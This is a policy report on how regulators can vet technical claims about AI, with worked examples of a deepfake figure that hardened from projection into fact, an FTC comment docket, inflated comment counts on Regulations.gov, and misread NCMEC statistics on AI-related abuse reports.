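# How standards bodies and regulators can vet technical claims about AI

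## What is claimed, and who has to judge it

Governments and standards bodies that make rules about artificial intelligence rely on technical claims from others. A company may tell a regulator that its software recognises AI-written text 98% of the time, or a campaign group may warn a ministry that a new model makes fraud easier. This report uses "submitter" for anyone who puts such a claim before a public body, whether a firm, a charity or a professor writing alone. Often nobody independent has examined the claim before it arrives. Vetting it means finding out how far it can be relied on before basing a rule or standard on it.

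Over about a year, three UK government publications went from presenting a number of deepfakes as a projection to presenting it as a fact. (A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it seems authentic.) In early 2025, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* gave "a projected eight million" as the number that would be shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Negreiro (2025) repeated the forecast that July in *Children and deepfakes*, written for the European Parliament's research service. On 5 February 2026, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* gave eight million as an estimate of the number shared in 2025. Two weeks later, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated that eight million "were shared". None of these publications cites a count that would justify the change.

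The origin of the number is unclear. Salivio (2026), in *Deepfake boom fuels relentless wave of celebrity scams*, credited a projection of eight million to a firm called DeepStrike, but that projection concerned files produced, not files shared. The number may instead have come from extending an old growth rate. Going from 500,000 to eight million in two years takes exactly four doublings, one every six months, and Discover Magazine's *Deepfakes* had reported the same rate years earlier, when the firm Sensity had found 49,081 deepfake videos online. This explanation is a guess, and even if it is right, the true figure could still be close to eight million, or well above it. The British government used the number to introduce a programme for testing deepfake detectors, which might be worth having even if the true figure were a tenth as large. But anyone who read the 2026 figure as a measurement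 overestimated what the government knew.

### Three kinds of claim

Most technical claims about AI that reach public bodies are that a detector works, that a system is dangerous or safe, or that a system can or cannot do some task. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

A regulator can learn little about a detector from a single accuracy figure. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy, showed this. A regulator needs the detector's recall (the share of fakes it finds) and its false positive rate (the share of genuine items it wrongly flags). It also needs a rough estimate of the base rate, the share of fakes among everything the detector will see. If only one item in a thousand is fake, most of the detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom errs. The test material also has to resemble what the detector will handle in use. British officials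 learned this from their Deepfake Detection Challenge, for which the organisers assembled about two million real and synthetic items. The UK government reported afterwards that a dataset "more representative of real-world operational scenarios" would have helped.

Claims of danger and safety are about consequences, so the evidence for them has to include a comparison. If a model can explain how to commit a crime, the body judging the claim needs to know what a person could already find out without the model. The difference is the marginal risk. An uplift trial measures part of that difference by giving some people a task with AI help and others the same task without it. Counts of incidents, such as the deepfake figure, also belong in this category, though a count alone doesn't measure how much harm the average incident does.

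Sometimes later events provide the evidence for judging a claim. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said that AI was amplifying it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published after that year's elections, examined actual cases and concluded that political misinformation was not an AI problem. Seventy-eight cases is a small sample, limited to one year's tools and voters, but it is the sort of evidence that was not available when the forecast was made. A claim of safety is harder to support than either of these, because a finding of no harm is only as reliable as the search behind it. The body judging the claim has to ask who looked, for how long, with what access to the system, and whether they wanted to find anything.

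One recorded success proves that a system can do a task, but not that it does so reliably, so the body also needs the number of attempts, the version of the model, the help it received and some assurance that the answers were not in its training data. A claim that a system cannot do a task rests on failed tests, which show only that particular testers, with a particular model and budget, did not get it to work. The next version may succeed within months. Many claims are of more than one kind. For example, "This model helps a novice to make a weapon" is a claim about both capability and danger, and the claim about capability can be true while the claim about danger is false.

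Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023) submitted *Before the National Telecommunication and Information* to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was asking how to hold AI developers to account. They argued that vendors should have to write down a system's intended uses and claimed performance, and support these with evidence that outsiders can check. The evidence could be mathematical analysis, formal verification (a proof that the software has a stated property), repeatable tests within the stated uses, or a record of where the training data came from. Vendors would have to establish the claims again after any significant change.

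The comment also makes a technical claim of its own, that such checking is feasible for complex AI systems. Canetti and colleagues support it with a footnote citing published research. Judging by the titles, much of that research is on neural networks that control machines or on networks of a deliberately simplified type. An agency official reading the comment would have to ask whether the same methods work on a large general-purpose model, because claims from academics need the same scrutiny as those from other submitters.

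### How claims arrive

In the United States, the main route is notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment on it, usually through Regulations.gov. The comments and the agency's own documents make up the docket. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days for comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme, puts the usual range at 30 to 90 days. The agency must review the comments, and when it publishes the final rule, it must respond to them and explain the rule's basis and purpose. A court may later strike down a rule that the agency made arbitrarily. Agencies also open dockets for general inquiries without having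 proposed a rule, and Canetti and colleagues submitted their comment to one of these.

Agency staff read the submitted comments, and the number varies enormously. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) describes a few dozen as typical, but thousands when an organisation runs a campaign. Staff have to consider a submitted accuracy figure and respond to it, but the general procedure does not require them to test it by running the detector.

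An agency may issue a final rule without a comment period if it finds good cause, for instance in an emergency. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies had cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025. An interim final rule is one that an agency issues without first proposing it, so the share among all rules is far lower. Guidance documents need no comment period either, and much of what agencies tell companies about AI could take that form.

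The European Union's nearest equivalent comes earlier, while the European Commission is still preparing a proposal. The Commission publishes a "call for evidence", a short document describing the problem and the options, often with a questionnaire. The Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) counts opinions and "stakeholder input" as evidence, along with statistics and measurements. It gives the public 12 weeks to answer a questionnaire, or four weeks to comment if there is only a call. Officials publish the contributions and a summary, and must explain how far they took the views into account. They don't have to reply to individual submitters, whereas an American agency must publicly answer the substance of a comment. If a company submits a doubtful figure to the Commission, the company and its critics may never learn how officials judged it.

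These rules are changing. *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, dated 28 April 2026, commits the European Commission to try to consult the public only once on each initiative, and allows it to cut the 12 weeks by up to six where it also consults in other ways. Of the 288 submissions on the reform itself, 100 came from business associations, 65 from non-governmental organisations, 22 from companies and 11 from academic or research institutions. The reform concerned lawmaking, so the mix for an AI consultation may differ. If it is similar, about 4% of submissions would come from academic or research institutions.

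Evidence also comes in through impact assessments, in which officials compare the likely effects of different options before proposing a law. The officials write these assessments themselves, drawing on consultation responses, commissioned studies and published figures. In the EU, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the quality of the assessment. In the United States, agencies send "significant" rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. These include rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more and, as Harvard EELP notes, rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, which an AI rule may well do. For economically significant rules, the agency must also weigh costs against benefits, and the office reviews that analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service, the office also checks that the rule fits the President's policy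 preferences. Reviewers of these documents may object that a number has no source, but neither the EU nor the US review requires anyone to repeat the measurement.

This route also has gaps. Alemanno's *Codifying Better Regulation* describes how the Commission's 2025 "omnibus" packages, which changed several laws at once and touched on digital rights, went ahead without the usual consultation and impact assessment. The European Ombudsman found maladministration that November. Under the 2026 reform, the Commission may still, in exceptional cases, publish its analysis up to three months after adopting a proposal. Claims can also enter later, through amendments. The Commission observes that the European Parliament no longer assesses the impact of its own amendments and that the Council, where the member states sit, has never done so.

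Advisory committees are a smaller and more expert audience. Agency staff prepare papers for the members, companies may present their results, and the members add what they know from their own work. US law requires most committees that advise federal agencies to meet in public and have a balanced membership. In Europe, the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. Committee members can ask much sharper questions than a clerk working through a docket, but their duty is to advise, and they seldom have a laboratory or a testing budget. A committee can therefore endorse a result that none of its members has seen reproduced.

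In a standards working group, largely the same people submit proposals and review them. National standards bodies, and in some organisations companies directly, send experts who propose text, comment on each other's drafts and agree on a final document. Many of these experts work for firms that will have to follow it. If one of them proposes that a detector should reach 95% recall, the others may or may not know from experience whether that is realistic, and the ordinary process does not require a trial before the number goes in. If the European Commission then cites the finished document as a harmonised standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

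### What peer review covers

Admitting only peer-reviewed evidence is not enough to vet a technical claim, because peer review checks less than its reputation suggests. An editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who judge whether the method suits the question, whether the reported results support the conclusions and whether the work adds anything new. AI conferences, where much of the field publishes, do the same on a deadline. Reviewers work mainly from what the researchers wrote, seldom see all the raw data and rarely repeat the experiment.

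Reviewers have little reason to check a background figure that a paper's findings do not depend on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) presents a collection of real-world deepfakes for testing detectors, and its introduction mentions an estimate that 500,000 deepfakes were shared on social media in 2023. A reviewer could examine the collection carefully without checking that estimate. An official who then cites the paper for the number is citing a figure that the researchers only repeated from elsewhere.

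Much of the evidence about AI is never peer reviewed. Companies publish reports on their own models, vendors run their own tests and print the results in brochures, and researchers post preprints, which are manuscripts put online before review or instead of it. Some of this is due to secrecy or marketing, but a lot of it is due to timing. Journal review commonly takes months. A docket that stays open for 60 days will close before a journal could review a study of a newly released model, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the study appears. A body that insisted on reviewed evidence would therefore often be regulating outdated systems.

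An unreviewed claim may still be right. The submitter is often the only party with access to the usage logs or the unreleased model, and sometimes has no motive to exaggerate, as when a company reports a flaw in its own product. Rejecting every unreviewed claim would mean rejecting most warnings while they were still useful.

How sure the body needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so one standard of proof does not suit every claim. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *L* the harm from ignoring it if it is true, and *C* the harm from acting on it if it is false. Acting is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is above the threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*). If ignoring a true warning would be nine times as harmful as heeding a false one, a probability above 10% is enough. If acting on a false claim would be nine times as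 harmful as ignoring a true one, as when a school would punish pupils based on a detector's result, the body should want more than 90%. Regulators will rarely have good values for *L* and *C*, and they can often do something between acting and ignoring, such as asking for a trial. But staff can still use the inequality to decide whether to run a check, which is worthwhile when the result could move *p* across the threshold.

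Staff should start with the checks that take the least effort. They sort the submissions to find the few claims that the decision depends on, and trace each important number to whoever first measured it, if anyone did. They also work out what a detector's error rates would mean at a realistic base rate, and ask what the testers compared to support a claim about capability or danger. Many claims will fail these checks or turn out not to matter. For the rest, it is worth demanding the data, having someone independent repeat the test, inviting outsiders to try to disprove the claim, and putting any remaining disagreements to a panel of experts. A number should go into a standard or a rule only after these steps, along with a written account of why the body believed it.

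## Sorting a comment docket to find the claims that matter

A docket may hold thousands of comments, but the rule depends on a handful of factual claims. Staff find those claims by removing duplicates, separating facts from opinions, writing down each technical claim once and deciding which to check first. This suits US law, under which the substance of the arguments is what matters. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

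### From comments to a list of claims

Campaigns often give supporters a template letter, which thousands of people send with few or no changes. Software can group these copies. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 44 US agencies and grouped them using MinHash. In its usual form, this method splits each comment into short overlapping runs of words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two comments, their similarity is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Identical comments score 1. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so MinHash reduces each set to a short list of numbers, chosen so that the share of numbers that match between two lists approximates the similarity.

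Staff then read one comment from each group, plus anything the other senders added. Suppose a teacher adds to a form letter that a detector flagged six of her pupils, and that all six had drafts proving the work was theirs. Her addition is the only evidence in the letter. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, allows for this approach in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). Agencies may post a single example of identical comments, or only the text that differs, but should still include the copies in the totals they report.

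To separate facts from opinions, staff can ask what observation would show a sentence to be wrong. A test could refute "the software wrongly flags one essay in fifty", but no observation would refute "schools should not let software accuse children". Many sentences mix fact and opinion and need splitting. "The software is too inaccurate for schools" combines an error rate, which staff can check, with a judgement about how much error a school should tolerate. PNNL, a US government laboratory, uses the term "bracketing" for dividing a submission into passages that each express one idea, so that a specialist can vet each one. Opinions still count, so staff send them to the officials who decide policy, and they send legal arguments to the lawyers.

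Each technical claim then gets one entry in a register, however many people made it. The entry states the claim in one sentence and lists the comments that contain it, the evidence given for it and the part of the proposal it affects. The entry should also count independent sources, because ten thousand copies of a claim are no better evidence than one. Forty clinics that each report their own false alarms would count as forty sources.

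Spangher and colleagues built something similar, using language models to extract 13.6 million claims and link them to provisions of the proposed rules. They looked only at provisions that require, permit or forbid something, and left the agencies' reasoning for later work. They acknowledge that many comments attack that reasoning, for example by disputing a scientific finding behind the rule. A register meant for vetting has to cover those findings too, so it should include the agency's own factual claims alongside the submitters'.

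To rank the entries, staff imagine that each claim is false and ask what they would change in the rule. If they would change nothing, the claim can wait. They can give each remaining claim a rough score of *qH*/*t*, where *q* is the chance that a check would change the decision, *H* is the harm that the change would avoid and *t* is the hours the check takes. With equal harm at stake, a two-hour check with a 20% chance of changing the rule scores 40 times as high as a 200-hour check with a 50% chance. The numbers will be guesses, and the score only sets the order of work. A slow check on a decisive claim still has to happen, so someone should start arranging it in the first week.

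### An example from the FTC's docket on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on what it called the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), an executive order had required the agency to explain how the federal law against deceptive business practices applies when developers alter a model's outputs to comply with state laws. The Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) showed 40 comments by 20 July, 11 days before the deadline.

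The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Most of their comment is constitutional argument for the lawyers to assess, but it also contains claims that staff could check. The table lists five of these claims in a suggested order for checking. Two of them involve system prompts, which are standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything.

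| Claim in the comment | Does the proposal depend on it? | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data on what consumers expect from AI | Yes, because the alleged deception consists of defeating those expectations | Read the proposal and its footnotes |
| "Accuracy" has no clear meaning for a language model's behaviour as a whole | Yes, because the FTC would have to show that accuracy fell | Look for factual tests with agreed answers |
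| Developers cannot build a useful model without making value choices, so no neutral version exists | Yes, because "suppression" implies a more accurate version | Compare one model before and after a single change |
| Disclosing system prompts would address the FTC's concern about steering | Only if the FTC considers disclosure instead | Run a model with and without its system prompt |
| In one study, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts | No | Read the study's question and how it recruited people |

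The first claim takes perhaps an hour to check. If it is true, the FTC has made an assertion about consumers without evidence, and should either support it or drop it.

The second and third claims are partly right. The groups describe how developers train a model further after its initial training, often using people's judgements of which answers are better, and that does involve choices. But the groups also accept that individual facts in a model's output can be right or wrong. The FTC could ask a model the same factual questions before and after a change and count the errors, without needing a neutral model for comparison. Staff should enter in the register the narrower claim that no single number measures a model's accuracy across all its uses. This claim damages the proposal less than the original would.

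The fourth claim is in tension with the third. If developers build their values into a model during training, publishing the system prompt will reveal only part of how they steer it. In a footnote, the groups themselves quote researchers who found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve.

The 89% matters least of the five, because it supports an alternative that the FTC had not proposed. A busy official might well start there anyway, since it is the most precise number and among the easiest to check. The groups also overstate it. They present the participants' answers as "strong public support", but the participants may not resemble the public, and "some level" of transparency could mean much less than compulsory publication.

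### Checking the references

When a claim has a footnote, staff check whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. Language models sometimes invent references, and invented references have appeared in a published government policy. To confirm that the work exists, staff search for its title and authors, then look in the journal or proceedings where it should be. They then compare the cited page with the claim. The work may be about different people or an older model, or its authors may have drawn a weaker conclusion.

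Suppose a comment has 80 references, and staff pick 20 at random and can't find two of them. That is 10% of the sample, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The full list could therefore include as few as two works that staff can't find or as many as about 25. Staff then read the 18 works they did find, and three don't support the sentences that cite them. Five of the 20 references have now failed one of the two checks, and the interval for the overall failure rate runs from about 9% to 49%.

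A work that staff can't find may still exist, because the title may contain a typing error or the link may have died. Even the careful FTC comment dates the same executive order 11 December 2025 in one footnote and 16 December in another, probably because one is the date of signing and the other of publication. Staff should next ask the submitter for copies of the two missing works. If none arrive, they should give those references no weight and check every remaining reference behind any claim near the top of the register. They shouldn't throw out the whole comment, because a claim with an invented footnote may still be true, and another submitter may have supported it properly.

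### Why the number of comments misleads

Until September 2026, anyone could add up to 999,999 to the number of comments that a US docket appeared to have received. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that people who attached a file to a comment had to say whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. If they ticked yes, they could enter any number up to that limit, and the site added it to the total.

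The two had tested this in July for *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). They chose a Bureau of Land Management docket with 310 comments and submitted one more, with an attachment they said represented 999,999 entities. By the next day, the docket's comment total was above a million.

Marcum and Haddad were investigating a rule on federal grants proposed by the White House budget office. News organisations had reported about 500,000 comments on it, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) gave the figure as 496,769. The docket now shows 164,654 posted comments, which is still a very large response but about a third of the reported number. The true total may be somewhat higher, because agencies don't post every comment, but Marcum and Haddad treat the posted number as roughly right.

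The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Six days later it relabelled the total as including unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, so the land docket still shows 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted. Marcum and Haddad also compared the two numbers for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The numbers matched closely for most rules, but a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada model showed 656,575 received and four posted. They could not prove that anyone had inflated the count.

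A large gap between comments received and comments posted can also have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, and Marcum and Haddad think this explains much of the gap on its 2026 water rule, for which it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095. The old question also had a legitimate use, which was to let an organisation file its members' comments together. A reader who had audited such bulk filings from 2005 to 2020 replied to the July article that the inflated ones had never come from legitimate organisations. He wanted bulk filing kept for organisations that could identify themselves, because separate submissions clog the docket.

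Even an accurate comment total would be weak evidence of whether a claim is true or what the public thinks. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* notes that commenters are not a representative sample. Stuart Shapiro, a former budget office official, told STAT that no administration would let the totals affect its final decision (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026). The totals may have more influence on local boards.

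### Doubts about who wrote a comment

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The vote followed more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Government Technology also ran the report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

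The agency tried to find out whether the senders were real. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three had no knowledge of it. The agency rightly said it could draw no definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

Three denials out of five replies is 60%, but even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, because someone who never wrote might reply in alarm or might delete an unexpected message from a government office. Without assumptions about the 167 people who didn't reply, we can only say that between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were sent without the named person's knowledge. The replies did give the agency a reason to investigate,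 although any of the three might have forgotten clicking a button on a campaign page.

Persistent follow-up would have helped more than a bigger mailing. If staff had chosen 60 names at random, followed up by phone and post, and reached 50 people, 30 of whom denied writing, then between 50% and 67% of the 60 attributions would have been false, whatever the other ten people said. Applying that range to all 20,000 would still involve sampling error, but the agency would have known that the problem was large.

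The effect of the emails is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Many opponents at the board meeting worried about the cost of upgrading homes and the strain on the power grid. Staff can check these factual claims without knowing who sent the emails.

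AI may not have written the comments. The syndicated headline calls them AI-generated, as does the subheading of Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). But the article under the syndicated headline says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive later told Takemura that it used none.

Staff who try to discard AI-written comments can seldom establish which ones those are. Detectors of AI text miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing. Whether AI wrote a comment also has little to do with whether its claims are true, since an engineer may use a model to tidy up a sound analysis and a lobbyist can write nonsense without one. Fraud doesn't require AI either. One student used software to submit over seven million comments under computer-generated names to the Federal Communications Commission's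 2017 docket on net neutrality, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023). Companies working for the broadband industry also submitted many comments under real people's names without their consent.

ACUS treats computer-generated and falsely attributed comments as separate problems, recommending that agencies flag or separate computer-generated comments where feasible and that people be able to request removal of comments falsely submitted in their names. It made these recommendations in 2021, before chatbots became a common writing aid. Its definition of a computer-generated comment, one whose substance comes from software rather than a person, is now much harder to apply. The second recommendation holds up better. GAO found that agencies have no duty under the Administrative Procedure Act to verify commenters' identities, but they should do so when a claim rests on personal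 experience, as the teacher's does. For other claims, specific evidence is a better filter than style. Spangher and colleagues found that the language models they tested wrote less specific comments than people did, with fewer citations, so prioritizing comments with checkable evidence would also rank much generated text lower.

### Letting language models do the sorting

Marcum and Paine calculate that Regulations.gov published an average of 1.52 million rulemaking comments a year between 2016 and 2025, up from about 46,000 a year between 2000 and 2007. Staff can't read them all closely, so agencies are turning to language models.

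*The need for trust* describes an early trial in which the AI company Imbue analysed about 1,200 submissions from individuals to the 2023 inquiry on AI accountability, the same inquiry to which Canetti and colleagues had submitted their comment. Imbue first asked a model what concerns the comments raised, but got more reliable answers by asking yes-or-no questions about each comment. Imbue's staff and a larger group of paid or volunteer outsiders answered the same questions for a sample of comments, and the company revised its questions where the answers disagreed. A question that combined loss of privacy with misuse of data worked worse than one about privacy alone. The model also had trouble with comments that used graphics or were not in English.

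Models have improved a lot since then, but the choice of question still matters. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about what food shops must stock. All four were good at telling support from opposition, agreeing with human labels 93% to 96% of the time on average on a test set of 150. When they had to name each comment's main argument in a word or two, they produced very different lists, from an average of 137 themes for one model to 237 for another. Some of the difference is only in wording. Still, an agency that tested its tool only on telling support from opposition would not know how reliably it could list the arguments.

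Giving the models 17 categories written by experts seemed to remove the deepest disagreements, but Najera and colleagues argue that it only hid them. A comment that makes two arguments still ended up in one category. This is a serious fault for a register of claims, because the second argument may be the one that would change the rule. It is safer to have two models each list every factual claim in a comment, quoting the words that express it. Staff can then read the comments on which the two lists differ.

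At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether commenters support a proposal, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to categorise comments. This raises a legal concern because agencies must give reasons for their decisions, but nobody can fully explain how a model reached its answer. In a discussion described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary*, one participant suggested processing comments separately from reviewing their substance and making people responsible for the review, which helps only if the important comments reach them.

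Some comments may never reach the model. Only about 71% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected were usable after processing, partly because software could not read some of the PDF files. Technical submissions often arrive as PDF attachments, so the unreadable files may contain a disproportionate share of the useful evidence, and a person should review them.

Staff should also read a random sample of the comments the model set aside as containing no technical claim. If they read 300 and find no claims, they can be about 95% confident that the model missed a claim in no more than 1% of the comments it set aside, which could still be 200 comments out of 20,000. ACUS is now studying how agencies process comments, including their use of AI, but Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) puts the vote on any recommendations at December 2027 or June 2028. Until then, each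 agency has to decide for itself how many missed comments it can accept.

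## Tracing a number back to its source

Staff can trace a number in five steps.

1. Find the first publication. Follow each citation to the one before it, and copy down the wording each time, because the wording often changes while the number stays the same. If the trail ends without a measurement, as it did for the eight million deepfakes, the register should describe the number as an estimate of unknown origin.
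2. Find out what the number counts. One offender can produce several reports, one report can contain hundreds of files, and many files can show the same child.
3. Find out who filled in the form, what instructions they had and what they gained by answering one way or the other.
4. Find the denominator, the total from which the counted cases come.
5. Ask what would make the figure jump without the world changing. A new law, a new box on a form or one enthusiastic new reporter can each do it.

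### The reports of AI-related abuse material

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American non-profit that collects tips about child sexual abuse and passes them to the police. US law requires online companies to report suspected abuse material to its CyberTipline. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. It counted 485,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.5 million for the full year.

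The New York Times was the first to publish the 485,000 figure, in July 2025. The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025) is a syndicated copy of the Times article, which opens by describing a "new flood" of material created by AI. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the Times ran a correction a day later to say that the reports also covered attempts to create such material. Most of the reports turned out to involve neither AI-generated material nor attempts to create it.

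The form that companies fill in had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed both companies and NCMEC staff about AI-generated abuse material, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for several reasons. A company might have found an AI-generated image, a user's typed request for one, an existing abuse photograph that a user had uploaded to a chatbot, or an existing abuse photograph in the data it was collecting to train a model. NCMEC's technical instructions gave only the first of these meanings. Companies could explain their reason in a text box, but they didn't have to.

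Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. Bloomberg reported why in January 2026, in an investigation that The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon was scanning material from outside sources before training its models on it. The scanning software turned each file into a short code, called a hash, and compared it with the hashes of known images of real victims. Some hashes match only identical files, but others stay similar when someone resizes an image or adds a filter, so the operator has to choose how close two hashes must be to count as a match. Amazon chose a loose setting to miss as little as possible.

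An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn divided 380,000 by 485,000 and concluded that at least 78% of the half-year's "Generative AI" reports involved no AI-generated abuse material. The calculation depends on Amazon's statement, but that statement is consistent with the detection method, since a tool that searches for copies of known images is not designed to find new ones.

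In April, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that almost none of the reports were about real abuse photographs. It had reported 1,098,047 items from its training data during 2025. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671. The scanner's precision, the share of flagged items that really were abuse material, was therefore about 0.4%. That figure can't be assumed to apply to tools that scan private messages, because they search different material. Amazon disclosed in its transparency report for 2025 that it had scanned billions of items, so even a very low false-alarm rate could produce a million false alarms.

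Amazon's review makes its scanning look careless but its training data look clean, so it is hard to say which result the company would have preferred. An outside check of a random sample would show whether the review is right, though few people may lawfully look at the files.

NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn within a day. It told her that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detail, but that companies decide what to put in their reports and no form can make up for what they leave out. Amazon had not included even the file or its hash. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* gives Amazon's account, which is that it told NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information to act on. Both accounts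 may be true, because Amazon could have warned NCMEC that the reports would lack detail without explaining what they were about.

The original article showed that Amazon had filed almost four-fifths of the reports in the category. When one company files so large a share, staff should ask that company what it is reporting before they draw any conclusion about the category. If Amazon had not answered, staff could have recorded that nobody knew what most of the reports were.

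### How other people used the number

Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* described the 485,000 as reports of AI-generated material, and treated them as confirming figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. The IWF had identified 1,286 AI-generated videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two a year earlier. But the IWF figure counts videos that someone has identified as AI-generated, while the 485,000 counts forms with a ticked box, so neither can confirm the other.

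US Senator Cornyn also used the number in a press release for a bill called the PROACTIV AI Data Act, citing "nearly half a million incidents" of AI-related abuse material as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. The number counted reports, not incidents, and most of the reports had nothing to do with AI-generated material. But the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish voluntary guidance on screening training data for known abuse material, which is what Amazon had been doing when it filed its reports. Correctly described, the 380,000 reports would have seemed much better evidence for this bill, at least until Amazon retracted nearly all of its reports. The guidance might still be worth having, if only to help companies set their thresholds.

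LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) records that the bill was introduced on 22 July 2025 and went to committee, with no later action. The misread number appeared in a senator's official case for the bill, which has not passed. Techdirt claims that resources were allocated because of the misunderstanding, but it doesn't identify any.

By April 2026 the Senate had a much better description of the figure. The Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* gave the 1.5 million with NCMEC's breakdown, including the 1.1 million from Amazon. Later articles left the breakdown out again. In August, an article published by NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, compared 4,700 reports in 2023 with 400,000 in 2025. The 400,000 is roughly the 1.5 million minus Amazon's reports, but the article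 doesn't mention Amazon or the subtraction. It also calls 182,000 of the reports "actionable", but NCMEC's online report doesn't describe them that way. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* made the same comparison in November, but warned that reports don't each represent a unique victim or image and that many don't establish what part AI played.

### What is left after the correction

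NCMEC published its breakdown on 31 March 2026, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

| Reports in 2025 | What they concerned |
|---|---|
| 1.1 million | Amazon's scans of training data |
| 12,000 | Abuse material in training data, from other companies |
| 7,000 | Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material |
| 30,000 | Users trying to generate it by uploading an image and typing a prompt |
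| 145,000 | Users altering or manipulating an abuse file with AI, without a prompt |
| 3,000 | Other uses, such as chat-based grooming |
| 133,000 | Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what |

Without Amazon, the rows add up to about 330,000, but subtracting 1.1 million from 1.5 million leaves about 400,000. Rounding could account for some of the difference. An official who wants to use either total should ask NCMEC about the rest.

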